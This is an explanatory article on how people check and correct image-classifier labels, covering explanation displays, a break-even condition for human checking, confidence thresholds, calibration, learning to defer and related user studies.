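# Human correction of image-classifier decisions using explanations

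## What does it mean to correct an image classifier, and when does correction help?

An image classifier is a model that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as 200 species of bird. Classifiers make mistakes, so a person often checks the label before anyone acts on it. To make the check easier, designers often add an explanation, a display of what led the classifier to its label. Human correction is anything the person can then do about a mistake, from typing in a different label to changing the classifier itself.

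*Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look does not always...* (Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues, 2024) gives a typical case. A classifier labels a photograph of a cardinal "Summer Tanager", another red bird. A person sees the photograph and the label and has to decide whether to accept it. Someone who knows birds will notice the beak, but others may have nothing better to go on than the incorrect label.

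### From a picture to a label

Most image classifiers are neural networks. ResNet-50, a widely used one, reduces a picture to 2,048 numbers that describe its visual features. A final layer combines these numbers into one raw score per class, so a classifier for 200 bird species produces 200 scores. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results, which makes the scores positive and makes them add up to 1. The class with the highest score is the top-1 label, and its rescaled score is the confidence, which the screen usually shows as a percentage. If "Summer Tanager" scored 0.62 and "Cardinal" 0.31, the person would see only "Summer Tanager, 62%".

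The classifier in the cardinal example, CHM-Corr, instead labels a new picture by comparing it with the pictures it was trained on. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022) introduced it in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*. CHM-Corr first retrieves the 50 training pictures that most resemble the new one as a whole. It then divides the new picture into a 7 by 7 grid of patches, finds the match for each patch in each of the 50 candidates, and ranks the candidates again by their five most similar pairs of patches. The most common class among the top 20 becomes the label, and the confidence is that class's share of the 20, so a class with only two pictures in the top 20 gives a confidence of 10%.

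Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the classifier is right, so about 80 of every 100 labels with 80% confidence are correct. Neither kind of confidence is necessarily calibrated, even if the classifier is accurate. A person who takes badly calibrated percentages at face value will trust the classifier too much or too little.

### What an explanation of the cardinal looks like

A heatmap colours the regions of the picture that counted most for the label. For the cardinal, it might highlight the red body but not the beak. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) includes two of the methods for computing heatmaps. GradCAM uses the network's last convolutional layer and how strongly the class score responds to changes there, while Extremal Perturbation searches for the small set of pixels that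 gives the class its highest score. Both methods show the person where the evidence was, but not whether the colour, shape or texture of the cardinal's body mattered.

An example-based explanation shows training pictures that resemble the new one. In the 2021 study, the person saw the three nearest pictures from the predicted class. CHM-Corr shows up to five and draws boxes around the patches it matched, so the cardinal would appear beside summer tanagers, with a box on each bird's red flank. All the examples come from the class the classifier chose, so the person can look for differences between the new picture and the tanagers but sees no cardinals for comparison.

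A concept list puts the evidence into words. For the cardinal it might read "red body: yes; crest: no; black face: no; thick beak: no", with a score beside each entry. A concept here is any feature people have a name for that the model predicts before it predicts the label, and a classifier that computes its label from such a list is a concept bottleneck model. Unlike the other two displays, the list lets a person point to the exact entry that is false, such as "thick beak: no" here, since the bird in the photograph has a thick beak.

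### Three kinds of correction

The simplest correction is an override, in which a person rejects the classifier's label, "Summer Tanager", and enters "Cardinal". This doesn't change the classifier, so it may well give the next cardinal the same wrong label.

A person can also edit what the classifier relied on and have it classify the image again. CHM-Corr++, the interface that Nguyen and colleagues built on top of CHM-Corr in 2024, lays the 7-by-7 grid over the photograph and lets the user pick which patches the classifier should compare. The classifier predicted "Summer Tanager" from patches on the bird's body alone, and "Cardinal" when the user's selection also covered the beak. With a concept list, the user would change "thick beak" from no to yes and the model would recompute the label. Papers call this step an intervention; "concept correction" is a plainer name. In both cases the classifier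 produces the new label, which may also be wrong, so the person has to judge a second answer.

The third possibility is to change the model for later images. This is easy with a classifier like CHM-Corr, which uses its training pictures each time it classifies an image, so an operator can change later answers by adding, removing or relabeling those pictures. An ordinary neural network needs further training. In explanatory interactive learning, people correct the model's explanations during training as well as its labels, for example by marking a branch behind the bird as irrelevant. Correcting explanations is useful even when the label is right. If a classifier correctly identifies a cardinal because of the feeder it sits on, there is no label to override, but the same fault will cause an error on some other picture.

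An explanation serves a different purpose in each case. For an override, it has to help the person check whether the label is true. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. In their clearest example, a program answers that a maze has a way through and highlights the path as its explanation. Following the path with a finger takes seconds, much less time than solving the maze. A heatmap on a bird photo doesn't allow a similar check, because it shows what went into the label but not whether the bird is a tanager. Example pictures come somewhat closer, because the person can compare the bird's beak with the beaks in the examples.

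Fok supports the argument with a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. In five of them, people and AI together clearly beat either alone, and in all five the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. Three more are ambiguous, because people did as well when shown only the AI's answer and confidence. None of the five concerned image classification. Most came from question answering, where a passage from a trusted source can confirm or refute an answer. The pattern is suggestive, but Fok treats verifiability as a matter of degree, and readers could dispute how the table classifies individual studies.

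Editing and changing the model instead require faithful explanations, which show what the classifier actually used. Fok limits the verification argument to single decisions and accepts that faithful explanations may well help people debug a model. An unfaithful heatmap would lead a person to repair a part that had no bearing on the error. CHM-Corr avoids this problem because the patches it shows are the ones that produced the ranking. Explanations computed after the classifier has finished are not guaranteed to be faithful.

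### When checking every picture beats leaving the classifier alone

It may seem obvious that a second pair of eyes can only help. That follows if the second pair of eyes is never wrong, and some formal work does assume this. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026), which models how to choose cases for human review, takes reviewers' labels to be perfectly correct and leaves imperfect reviewers to future work. Real checkers miss wrong labels and reject right ones. Four quantities decide whether their work pays:

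- a is the classifier's accuracy, the share of pictures whose top-1 label is right.
- r is the share of wrong labels that people reject.
- q is the share of those rejected wrong labels that people then replace with the right class.
- w is the share of right labels that people reject by mistake.

Start with the pictures that the classifier got right, a share a of the total. People keep a fraction 1 − w of these labels, so a(1 − w) of all pictures stay right. Assume that a right label, once rejected, is lost. This is reasonable where the person must then enter some other class, because every other class is wrong. The remaining pictures, a share 1 − a, started with a wrong label. People reject a fraction r of those and put the right class on a fraction q of the rejected ones, which adds (1 − a)rq. Accuracy after checking is therefore

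a(1 − w) + (1 − a)rq

Without any checking, accuracy is a. Checking wins when the labels that people repair outnumber the ones they spoil, that is, when (1 − a)rq > aw. Dividing both sides by w(1 − a) gives the break-even condition:

rq / w > a / (1 − a)

The left side compares how often checkers repair a wrong label with how often they spoil a right one. The right side is the odds that a label is right, which depends only on the classifier. A better classifier leaves fewer wrong labels to repair and more right labels that checkers could mistakenly reject.

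In the bird study that introduced CHM-Corr, the classifier is 83.27% accurate on CUB, a standard collection of bird photographs in 200 species. Nguyen and colleagues found that people who saw its explanations rejected 53.45% of its wrong labels and accepted 85.99% of its right ones, so w is 14.01%. The study asked participants only whether the label was right, so q is unknown. In the best case, everyone who rejects a wrong label knows the right species, and q = 1.

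Out of 1,000 bird pictures, about 833 start with a right label and 167 with a wrong one. People reject roughly 117 of the right labels and 89 of the wrong ones. Even if they name the birds in those 89 pictures correctly, only 805 pictures end up with the right label, and accuracy falls from 83.3% to about 80.5%. The condition is not met, because rq/w is 3.8 and a/(1 − a) is 5.0. If people could name only half of those 89 birds, accuracy would fall to about 76%.

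To be useful on this task, these checkers would have had to reject about 70% of the wrong labels with w unchanged, or bring their rate of mistaken rejections below 10.7% with r unchanged. Their existing performance would have been good enough to help a classifier with less than about 79% accuracy.

Checkers must be much more reliable to improve a more accurate classifier. The table applies the bird study's r and w to classifiers of different accuracy, again with q = 1. The last column is for a checker who catches and repairs every wrong label, and gives the share of right labels that this checker could reject before doing net harm.

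| Classifier accuracy | Ratio rq/w needed | Accuracy after checking | Rejected right labels at break-even, if the checker repairs every wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 69.7% | 100% |
| 83.27% | 5.0 | 80.5% | 20.1% |
| 90% | 9 | 82.7% | 11.1% |
| 95% | 19 | 84.4% | 5.3% |
| 99% | 99 | 85.7% | 1.0% |

At 99% accuracy, even a checker who reviews every image and fixes every wrong label does harm if they also reject slightly more than one right label in a hundred. This complicates combining different kinds of correction, because changing the model to do better on later images raises its accuracy, a, which makes routine overriding harder to justify.

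The condition counts every error equally, but in some uses one kind of error does far more harm than another. For example, missing a cancer is worse than ordering an unnecessary second test. A hospital might sensibly accept lower overall accuracy to miss fewer cancers, and it would then have to weight both sides of the condition by how much harm each kind of error does.

### Why a test set with half its labels wrong can mislead

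Researchers seldom test people on the natural mix of right and wrong labels. For each classifier in the bird study, Nguyen and colleagues drew 300 pictures with right labels and 300 with wrong ones. A good practical reason is that if 99 labels in 100 are right, a participant who checks 30 pictures will usually see no errors, and the experimenter learns nothing about r. A natural mix also makes blind acceptance look good, because someone who accepts every label from a 99% accurate classifier will score 99%.

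But when half the classifier's labels in a set are wrong, the top row of the table applies and the ratio needed is 1, so any checkers who repair wrong labels more often than they spoil right ones will appear to improve on the classifier. The CHM-Corr users scored 69.72% on such a set, which looks like a gain of nearly 20 points. On the natural mix of right and wrong labels, the same behaviour produces a loss of nearly three points.

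The mix of right and wrong labels can even reverse which of two interfaces does better. The bird study also tested a plain nearest-neighbour classifier, whose explanations showed similar training pictures without any matched patches. Its users did worse on their half-wrong set, scoring 64.75%, because they rejected only 33.22% of the wrong labels. But their overall score implies that they rejected only about 3.7% of the right ones. Their ratio, at q = 1, is therefore about 8.9, and at this classifier's accuracy of 85.46% a ratio of only 5.9 is needed to break even. Checking would raise accuracy to about 87% if people could name every bird whose label they rightly rejected, and would break even if they could name about two thirds of them. Lay people may well name fewer than that, and the two groups judged different pictures with different labels, so the comparison does not establish that plain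 examples are better. It does show that a ranking from a half-wrong test set cannot be applied to ordinary use without recalculating it for the mix of labels found there.

The 2021 study by Nguyen and colleagues estimated people's accuracy on a natural mix of images. They sorted pictures into six groups, according to whether the label was right and how hard the picture should be to judge, then weighted people's accuracy in each group by how common the group is in the full dataset. On photographs of dog breeds, many of which most people cannot tell apart, people working with the classifier were 76.45% accurate, compared with 81.14% for the classifier alone. On ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes are mostly familiar, people who saw only the label and its confidence reached 84.79%, compared with 80.79% for the classifier alone. Human checking can therefore improve accuracy on a natural mix of images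 when people can tell the classes apart.

All of these projections assume that r and w stay the same when wrong labels become rarer, which is doubtful. Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, asked people to search pictures for a letter T among shapes resembling an L, with help from a simulated model that drew a box around each supposed T. Some boxes surrounded an L in a picture that contained no T, and a person could catch such an error just by looking inside the box. People caught nearly all of these errors when the model was right half the time, but significantly fewer when it was right 95% of the time. The evidence for high-accuracy models is limited, since each participant in the 95% group saw only two such errors, and a follow-up experiment with models of 70% to 90% accuracy found a downward trend that was not statistically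 significant.

Work on rare targets suggests that w would change as well. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed data from students who sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous without AI advice. When one cell in ten was cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average. As cancerous cells became more common, the students missed fewer of them but raised more false alarms. If people treat wrong labels as they treat rare cells, a very accurate classifier will lower both r and w, and the ratio between them could rise or fall. A fall in w matters a lot when nearly all labels are right, so projections from a half-wrong test set could understate the benefit of correction as well as overstate it. Finding out which happens in a given task would require measuring r and w at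 a realistic error rate.

### Rejecting a label is only half of replacing it

In an accept-or-reject task, people only say whether the classifier's label is right. If the picture shows a cardinal, a person who answers no to "Is this a Summer Tanager?" is scored as correct even if they can't name the bird. Labelling accuracy counts them as correct only if they give the right name. On a natural mix, accept-or-reject accuracy is a(1 − w) + (1 − a)r, which is the earlier expression with q set to 1. It therefore exceeds labelling accuracy by (1 − a)r(1 − q), the share of pictures whose wrong label people reject but fail to replace with the right one. The gap will be small for household objects and may be large for bird species.

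The classifier's own score in these studies should be read with the same care. In the bird study, "AI-only" accuracy comes from a rule that accepts a label if the classifier's confidence passes a threshold and rejects it otherwise. CHM-Corr scores 85.48% under this rule, a little over two points above its labelling accuracy, because rejecting a wrong label counts as correct even though the rule doesn't replace it. Nguyen and colleagues compare that figure with the users' 69.72% and conclude that leaving every decision to people is less accurate. However, the users' figure comes from a set in which half the labels were wrong, while the classifier was scored on the natural mix of right and wrong labels. With both on the natural mix, the gap shrinks from about 16 points to about 5, so the conclusion still holds.

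### Over-reliance, under-reliance and complementarity

Over-reliance means accepting the classifier's label when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, use the terms this way for AI advice in general. They distinguish both from trust, an attitude that people report in questionnaires and that may not match their behavior. In the notation above, the over-reliance rate is 1 − r and the under-reliance rate is w, so the CHM-Corr users accepted 46.55% of the wrong labels and rejected 14.01% of the right ones.

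Published rates of over-reliance and under-reliance are not always comparable. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) asks people for their own answer first and then looks only at cases where that answer differed from the AI's. It defines over-reliance as switching to a wrong recommendation and under-reliance as failing to switch to a right one. A person who independently made the same mistake as the AI is therefore not counted, but would be in the bird study, which showed people the label from the start. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a multi-step procedure and 4 showed everything at once, with some using both.

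Separate figures for right and wrong labels show trade-offs that a single accuracy score hides. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested several kinds of support on visual puzzles. When people saw explanations written by a language model, they agreed with 84.2% of the AI's correct predictions and recovered from 16.2% of its incorrect ones. When they saw predicted probabilities instead, they agreed with 75.8% and recovered from 37.5%. If recovering means ending on the right answer, the recovery rate is the product rq, and dividing it by the share of correct predictions that people rejected gives about 1.0 for explanations and 1.5 for probabilities. People with those rates would improve on an AI only if its accuracy were below about 51% with explanations or 61% with probabilities. They were still far more accurate with AI help (between 53.5% and 60.5%) than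 without it (24.6%).

This is why "better than the person alone" is a weak test. Complementarity is a stricter test, which requires team accuracy, the share of images labelled correctly once the person's and the classifier's decisions are combined, to exceed the accuracy of the person alone and that of the classifier alone. The break-even condition covers the comparison with the classifier. An expert who outperforms the classifier must also do better with its help than without it. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) observes that the team's answer can differ from both the person's first guess and the classifier's label. For example, someone who first guessed "Scarlet Tanager" might see the classifier's "Summer Tanager", compare the beaks in the example pictures and settle on "Cardinal".

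Complementarity is uncommon in experiments. *Confirmation bias* (2025) summarises a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, covering many tasks besides those involving images. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, although the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall gain or loss. The combination usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger, but better than either alone when people were stronger. The loss with a stronger AI is expected from the break-even condition, since a stronger classifier leaves people fewer errors to correct and more right answers that they could wrongly change.

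The European Union will require some image classifiers to let people override them, whether or not correction helps overall. The European Commission's *Article 14* text of the AI Act says that makers of high-risk AI systems must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on them, interpret their output, override it and stop the system. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) applies this duty from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

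## Which images should a person check?

To limit how many correct labels people change to wrong ones, a system can accept the labels that are probably correct and send only the rest to a person. Systems usually separate the two groups with a confidence threshold.

### A confidence threshold on 1,000 images

For a threshold T, such as 80%, the rule has three steps:

1. Classify the image and record the top-1 label and its confidence.
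2. If the confidence is T or higher, accept the label automatically.
3. If the confidence is below T, send the image to a person, whose label becomes the final answer.

To choose T, designers need a set of images that people have labeled and whose true classes are known. They try many values of T on this set and keep the one that gives the highest team accuracy. The table below uses invented numbers for 1,000 such images.

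| Classifier's confidence | Images | Classifier right | Person right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 500 | 495 | 450 |
| 80% to just under 95% | 200 | 184 | 170 |
| 60% to just under 80% | 150 | 105 | 108 |
| Under 60% | 150 | 66 | 102 |
| All images | 1,000 | 850 | 830 |

With T at 80%, the system accepts 700 of the classifier's labels, of which 679 are right, and sends the other 300 images to the person. The person labels 210 of those correctly, compared with 171 for the classifier. Although the person is less accurate than the classifier overall, together they get 889 images right, compared with 850 for the classifier alone and 830 for the person alone.

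Raising T to 95% requires 500 checks and gives only 875 right answers, because the person now relabels images that the classifier handles better. Lowering T to 60% halves the checks to 150 and still gives 886 right answers. Accuracy peaks when T is the confidence at which the person and the classifier are equally likely to be right, but checking the images just below that confidence adds very little. Here, the 150 extra checks add three right answers, so a designer who has to pay for people's time would probably choose 60%.

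The threshold also makes it easier for checking to break even. The classifier is right on 85% of all the images but on only 57% of the 300 below the 80% threshold, so the ratio of repaired to spoiled labels that checkers need (rq/w) falls from 5.7 to 1.3. The bird checkers' best-case ratio of 3.8 would be more than enough, provided they did as well on harder pictures. If the person in the example labelled only 150 of the 300 images correctly, the team would get 829 right, fewer than the classifier alone.

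Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, built a system of this kind for camera traps, which photograph wildlife when something moves nearby. The classifier scores each photograph from 0 (no animal) to 1 (animal). Middle scores indicate doubt, so people check every image that scores between two thresholds. The team searched for the most accurate pair of thresholds within a limit on how many images people could check. They settled on having people check about 1% of images, and estimated that this would cut a month's viewing from 302 hours to at most about three.

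On a test set of about 150,000 images, the rule selected 1,297 for people to check. The classifier was 57.7% accurate on those and 97.8% accurate on the rest, so the rule did find difficult images. On these figures, though, people would see only about 550 of the classifier's roughly 3,800 errors. The other errors would go unchecked because their scores look safe.

### When confidence is a poor guide

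A threshold of 80% is easy to interpret only if confidence is calibrated. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which Gharoun, Khorshidi and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration*, define by sorting predictions into bins according to their confidence:

expected calibration error = sum over bins of (share of images in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

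Suppose the average confidence in the four rows of the table is 98%, 88%, 70% and 50%. The accuracies are 99%, 92%, 70% and 44%, so the gaps are 1, 4, 0 and 6 percentage points. The average gap, weighted by each row's share of the images, is 2.2 points, or an error of 0.022.

Older neural networks tended to be overconfident, which lets mistakes pass a fixed confidence threshold and go unchecked. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that three newer image classifiers were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. One of them, ConvNeXt, was 86.2% accurate with a calibration error of 0.094. An underconfident classifier sends people more correct labels to check, which wastes their time and gives them more chances to replace a correct label with a wrong one.

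A common repair is temperature scaling, which divides all the raw class scores by one constant before softmax. A constant above 1 lowers the confidence and a constant below 1 raises it, while the top-1 label stays the same. Engineers fit the constant on images with known labels. In Hekler's tests, temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's calibration error to 0.016. It can make calibration worse when new images differ greatly from those used to fit the constant. On the two most severe levels of artificial image corruption, it left another new model, EVA, with a calibration error 0.018 and 0.034 higher than with no repair.

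Good calibration is also not enough for choosing images. A classifier that is right on 85% of images and gives every label a confidence of 85% has zero calibration error, yet any confidence threshold sends people either all the images or none. The confidence also has to discriminate, with right labels getting higher values than wrong ones. Gharoun's team point out that averaging within a confidence bin can hide confident mistakes among confident right answers.

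Training a second network to predict whether the classifier's label is right can improve discrimination. Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, compared such a network with softmax confidence. In two rounds of eight participants each, people worked with two classifiers, both 80% accurate, and had five seconds per image to decide whether to take over the labelling. The screen showed a request for help on images that the system flagged as needing a person. With the second network's confidence, people reported about 40% more trust and the team scored about 5% better. The score also penalised people for taking over when the classifier was right, so it doesn't measure team accuracy alone. The sample was small, with 16 people recruited at one laboratory.

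In the first round, the threshold started at 50%, fell by five points whenever a person ignored a request for help, and rose by five points whenever a person stepped in without a request. This adapts the number of requests to the person's behaviour, but doesn't account for whether the label was wrong. A tired checker who ignores requests will get fewer of them, even if the classifier is making many mistakes.

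### Pictures of things the classifier never learned

A classifier trained only on cats and dogs has no class for a squirrel. Softmax still divides 100% between "cat" and "dog", and one of them may get nearly all of it, so the mistake can pass a confidence threshold. Engineers therefore add an out-of-distribution score, which estimates how much a new picture differs from the training images, and lower the confidence when the difference is large. The person who receives the picture also needs an option such as "other", because neither of the classifier's labels can be right.

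*Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria* (Harris, Capiola and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on whether a classifier helps people find its mistakes by giving low confidence both to likely mistakes and to unfamiliar images. The paper calls classifiers that do this "calibrated classification models". The researchers simulated the classifiers, deciding in advance which labels would be wrong and which would carry low confidence.

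In both experiments, online workers saw a grid of 15 animal pictures for 18 seconds, or 1.2 seconds per picture. The classifier's label appeared under each picture, and workers could change it using a menu. The picture's border was green if the classifier's confidence was at least 80% and yellow if it was lower. Workers started with a bonus of $5 and lost 25 cents for each picture that ended with the wrong label.

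In the group's 2024 experiment, 23 participants each worked through five grids of 15 pictures with each of four classifiers. The accurate classifiers labelled 14 pictures per grid correctly and the inaccurate ones labelled 10 correctly. The confident classifiers put a yellow border on one picture per grid and the unconfident ones on five. People finished with significantly fewer correct labels with the inaccurate but confident classifier than with any of the other three. At least four of its five mistakes in each grid had green borders, so people had to search the whole grid for them. People also took longest to decide on wrongly labelled pictures with this classifier, although the sample was too small for a firm result on time.

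With the accurate classifier, the number of yellow borders made no significant difference. In its unconfident version, at least four of the five yellow borders marked images that were labelled correctly, so false alarms made little difference when people could recognise a cat or dog at a glance. A programming fault in one grid of the worst condition marked some correct overrides as errors, which may have slightly lowered that condition's score. *Are you sure about that?* (Capiola, Harris and colleagues, 2025) later replicated the main pattern, so the fault is unlikely to explain it.

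The 2025 experiment, with 130 participants, kept accuracy and confidence fixed and varied the kind of mistake. Every grid had five wrong labels, all with yellow borders. One group saw mistakes on cats and dogs, which the classifier had supposedly learned to recognise, and the other saw mistakes on other small mammals, such as squirrels. Harris and colleagues predicted that people would correct the mistakes on unfamiliar animals faster and more often, because the reason for the low confidence would be obvious.

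| Where the five mistakes were | Mistakes corrected per grid | Time per wrongly labelled picture |
|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs (trained) | 4.57 | 9,647 ms |
| Other small mammals (untrained) | 4.25 | 9,102 ms |

As predicted, people were faster with the unfamiliar animals, by about half a second, but contrary to the prediction, they corrected fewer of the mistakes. Both differences were statistically significant. Harris's team suggest that the more understandable classifier made people complacent, or that they traded accuracy for speed. They also warn that the difference in corrections is small and could be spurious. People who saw the unfamiliar animals rated their understanding of how the classifier works more highly, but they were no more willing to rely on it.

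These borders were better than any real classifier's, because the yellow ones marked all the wrong labels and no correct ones. People still left about 9% of the mistakes on cats and dogs uncorrected, and 15% of those on other animals. Some participants checked every picture regardless of its border, and one said that having to do so "defeats the purpose of the algorithm".

Unlike an explanation, a confidence border shows only which label to doubt, not why the classifier chose that label or which part of the picture might show that it is wrong. That was enough for cats and dogs, which participants could identify themselves. With a bird they don't know, a yellow border would give them a reason to doubt the label but no way to check it. How the cue looks may matter too, but *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, found no direct comparison of different ways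 to show confidence, such as words and numbers.

### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold doesn't account for the person's abilities. Suppose a classifier is 55% confident in its labels for two photographs. One shows a distant brown bird that people name correctly 30% of the time, and the other shows a cardinal in an odd pose that they name correctly 95% of the time. An 80% threshold sends both to a person, although the classifier should label the brown bird itself.

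Learning to defer is a family of methods that estimate who is more likely to be right. As *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) sets out the standard version, the system has a classifier and a second component, the rejector, which decides for each image whether to use the classifier's label or the person's. The ideal rule is to defer when

probability that the person is right on this image > probability that the classifier is right on this image

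To learn the left side, the system needs images with both the true label and the person's answer. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested two methods that learn from such data. Compare Confidence trains a separate model of human error and subtracts its output from the classifier's confidence. Realizable Surrogate trains the classifier and the deferral score together. The designer then sets the coverage, the share of images that the classifier keeps. At 90% coverage, people check about one image in ten.

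Standard learning to defer needs training data that are expensive to collect, and the system needs retraining when the staff change. It also assumes that people's abilities stay the same over time. In *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, Bary, Macq and Petit (2025) avoid this training. Their classifier produces a short list of plausible labels, and their method then chooses the expert who is best at telling them apart. In tests on images of everyday objects and skin, this cut the labels needed from each expert by up to 91.3%.

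A further assumption, which Pesenti and colleagues give reasons to doubt, is that people do equally well whatever mix of images the system sends them. They tested their three methods, one of them a plain confidence threshold, on chest X-rays where the rarer of two classes made up 3.21% of the training images. With coverage set at 90%, the methods deferred about 10% of all images but between 38% and 48% of the rarer class. Deferring more of the rarer class is reasonable, since classifiers are often weak on rare classes, but the person then sees a very different mix from the one in the clinic.

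Pesenti's team tested whether the mix of classes affects people's accuracy by asking 226 people to each sort 150 deferred galaxy images into "smooth" and "non-smooth". People whose images came overwhelmingly from one class made more mistakes on that class than people who saw a more balanced set, whichever class was more common. Research on rare targets would suggest more mistakes on the rare class instead. Pesenti's exploratory analysis favours the explanation that a long run of identical answers makes people doubt themselves and change some, as happens in multiple-choice tests. If so, telling checkers what mix to expect might help, though the experiment didn't test this.

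### People may be weakest on the images they receive

Sending doubtful cases to people helps only if people do better on them than the model. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* with GPT-5-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, and more than 420 online workers. The tasks came from nine sources of text questions and transcripts, on subjects such as general knowledge, reading comprehension and deception by AI assistants, and the team removed any items with image links. Because no task involved images, the results are relevant to how to route cases between people and a model, but they are not direct evidence of how people judge images.

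On the 952 test items, the model was 68.9% accurate and a majority vote of people was 49.9% accurate. The best routing rule reached 69.3%, but the experiment was far too small to confirm that 0.4-point gain. On only 8.9% of items were people right and the model wrong, so even perfect routing would have reached about 78%. Confidence was also a poor guide to those items. On the deception transcripts, it separated the model's right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance, which recalibration cannot fix.

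Xu's team then looked at the 122 items on which the model's confidence was lowest, the ones a confidence threshold would send to people. Individuals working alone got only 28.4% of them right, compared with the model's 37.7%. Other participants, who saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each, got 38.3% right. Nearly all of the reliable improvement came from items that the model had answered correctly.

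| Low-confidence items | People alone | People shown the model's two answers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right (46 items) | 43.5% | 60.9% | +17.4 points |
| Model wrong (76 items) | 19.3% | 24.6% | +5.3 points, not significant |

Where the model was wrong, the effect could plausibly range from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 13, so some benefit is possible. But people still adopted the model's suggestion 61% of the time on those items. The participants were not experts, and specialists might resist bad suggestions better. A more basic problem is that the items the model got wrong were also much harder for people, as the column for people alone indicates.

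In the camera-trap study, Bondi and colleagues found the same pattern with images. They showed 198 people 80 photographs that the system had deferred, chosen so that the classifier was right on half. Without seeing the classifier's label, people were right on 66.3% of the photographs it had labelled correctly and 50.5% of those it had labelled wrongly, which is no better than guessing. An animal hidden in grass, for example, is hard for both people and the classifier to detect. Earlier volunteers had labelled camera-trap photographs in general with about 96% accuracy, but they were a different group, so the harder images may explain only part of the difference.

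If the classifier is right on 57.7% of deferred images, as it was on the full test set, then by a rough estimate people with those two accuracies would be right on about 59.6%. Deferral would therefore gain about two points on about 1% of the photographs, which is far too small to notice in the overall accuracy. Designers who estimate the benefit from people's average accuracy on all images will greatly overestimate it.

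The information shown with a deferred image can change people's accuracy by more than those two points. Bondi's participants were right 58.4% of the time with no information from the system and 61.9% when a message said that it had deferred, perhaps because the message made them look harder. Showing the classifier's label lowered accuracy on average. On photographs that the classifier had got wrong, people who saw only its label were right 41.9% of the time, less than the 50% expected from guessing. Bondi's team don't expect this result to hold for every task or level of expertise. Where it does hold, the interface should tell people that the image is doubtful and hide the label until they have given their own. It should also hide any explanation of the label until then, because a heatmap for "animal" or a row of similar animal pictures would reveal the label.

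## Do heatmaps and example images help people reject wrong labels?

Researchers usually test heatmaps and example images by asking people to accept or reject the classifier's label, with or without an explanation. A useful explanation should lead people to reject more wrong labels without rejecting many more right ones.

### Heatmaps or similar pictures

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested 320 lay people, about half on ImageNet's mostly familiar classes and half on 120 dog breeds. Each person saw one of five displays. One showed only the classifier's label and confidence. Three added a heatmap, made by GradCAM, by Extremal Perturbation, or by a program that highlights the most noticeable object in a picture without access to the classifier. The fifth added the three training pictures from the predicted class that were most similar to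 the new picture. Before each question, everyone read a short definition of the predicted class and saw three typical pictures of it.

For each of the two tasks, the team chose 450 images: 150 that the classifier had labelled correctly, 150 that it had labelled wrongly, and 150 adversarial images, which are photographs with tiny computed changes that cause a classifier to mislabel them. Two-thirds of the labels were therefore wrong, so a person who rejected every label would have scored about 67%.

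| Display | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Label and confidence only | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| GradCAM heatmap | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Heatmap of the most noticeable object | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Three similar pictures | 76.08% | 57.20% |

On ImageNet, people shown similar pictures did significantly better than people shown GradCAM or the object heatmap. They also scored nearly four points higher than people who saw only the label and confidence, but Nguyen and colleagues do not report that difference as significant. On dog images, people shown similar pictures and people shown Extremal Perturbation both did significantly worse than people who saw only the label and confidence.

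The dog result depends on how many labels are wrong. When the team left out the adversarial images and weighted the rest by how common each kind of picture is in the full dataset, people shown similar dog pictures were right 82.88% of the time. They were the only group to beat the classifier, which scored 81.14%. This is probably because people who saw explanations tended to accept more labels, which lowers accuracy when two in three labels are wrong but raises it when most are right.

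With the same weighting, similar pictures score about four points higher on ImageNet than the label and confidence alone, and the heatmaps score two to four points higher. One of those heatmaps was not based on the classifier, so part of the benefit may come from drawing people's attention to the main object, whatever the classifier used.

Example images help most when the wrong class is visibly different from the correct one. In one case, the classifier labelled a bee-eater "lorikeet". The three lorikeets shown as examples had a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the picture lacked, so a person could reject the label without knowing either species. Example images can also help people confirm a correct label that looks doubtful. When an African hunting dog was partly hidden, close-up pictures of other hunting dogs helped people accept the label. A heatmap would often highlight the animal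 whether the label was right or wrong.

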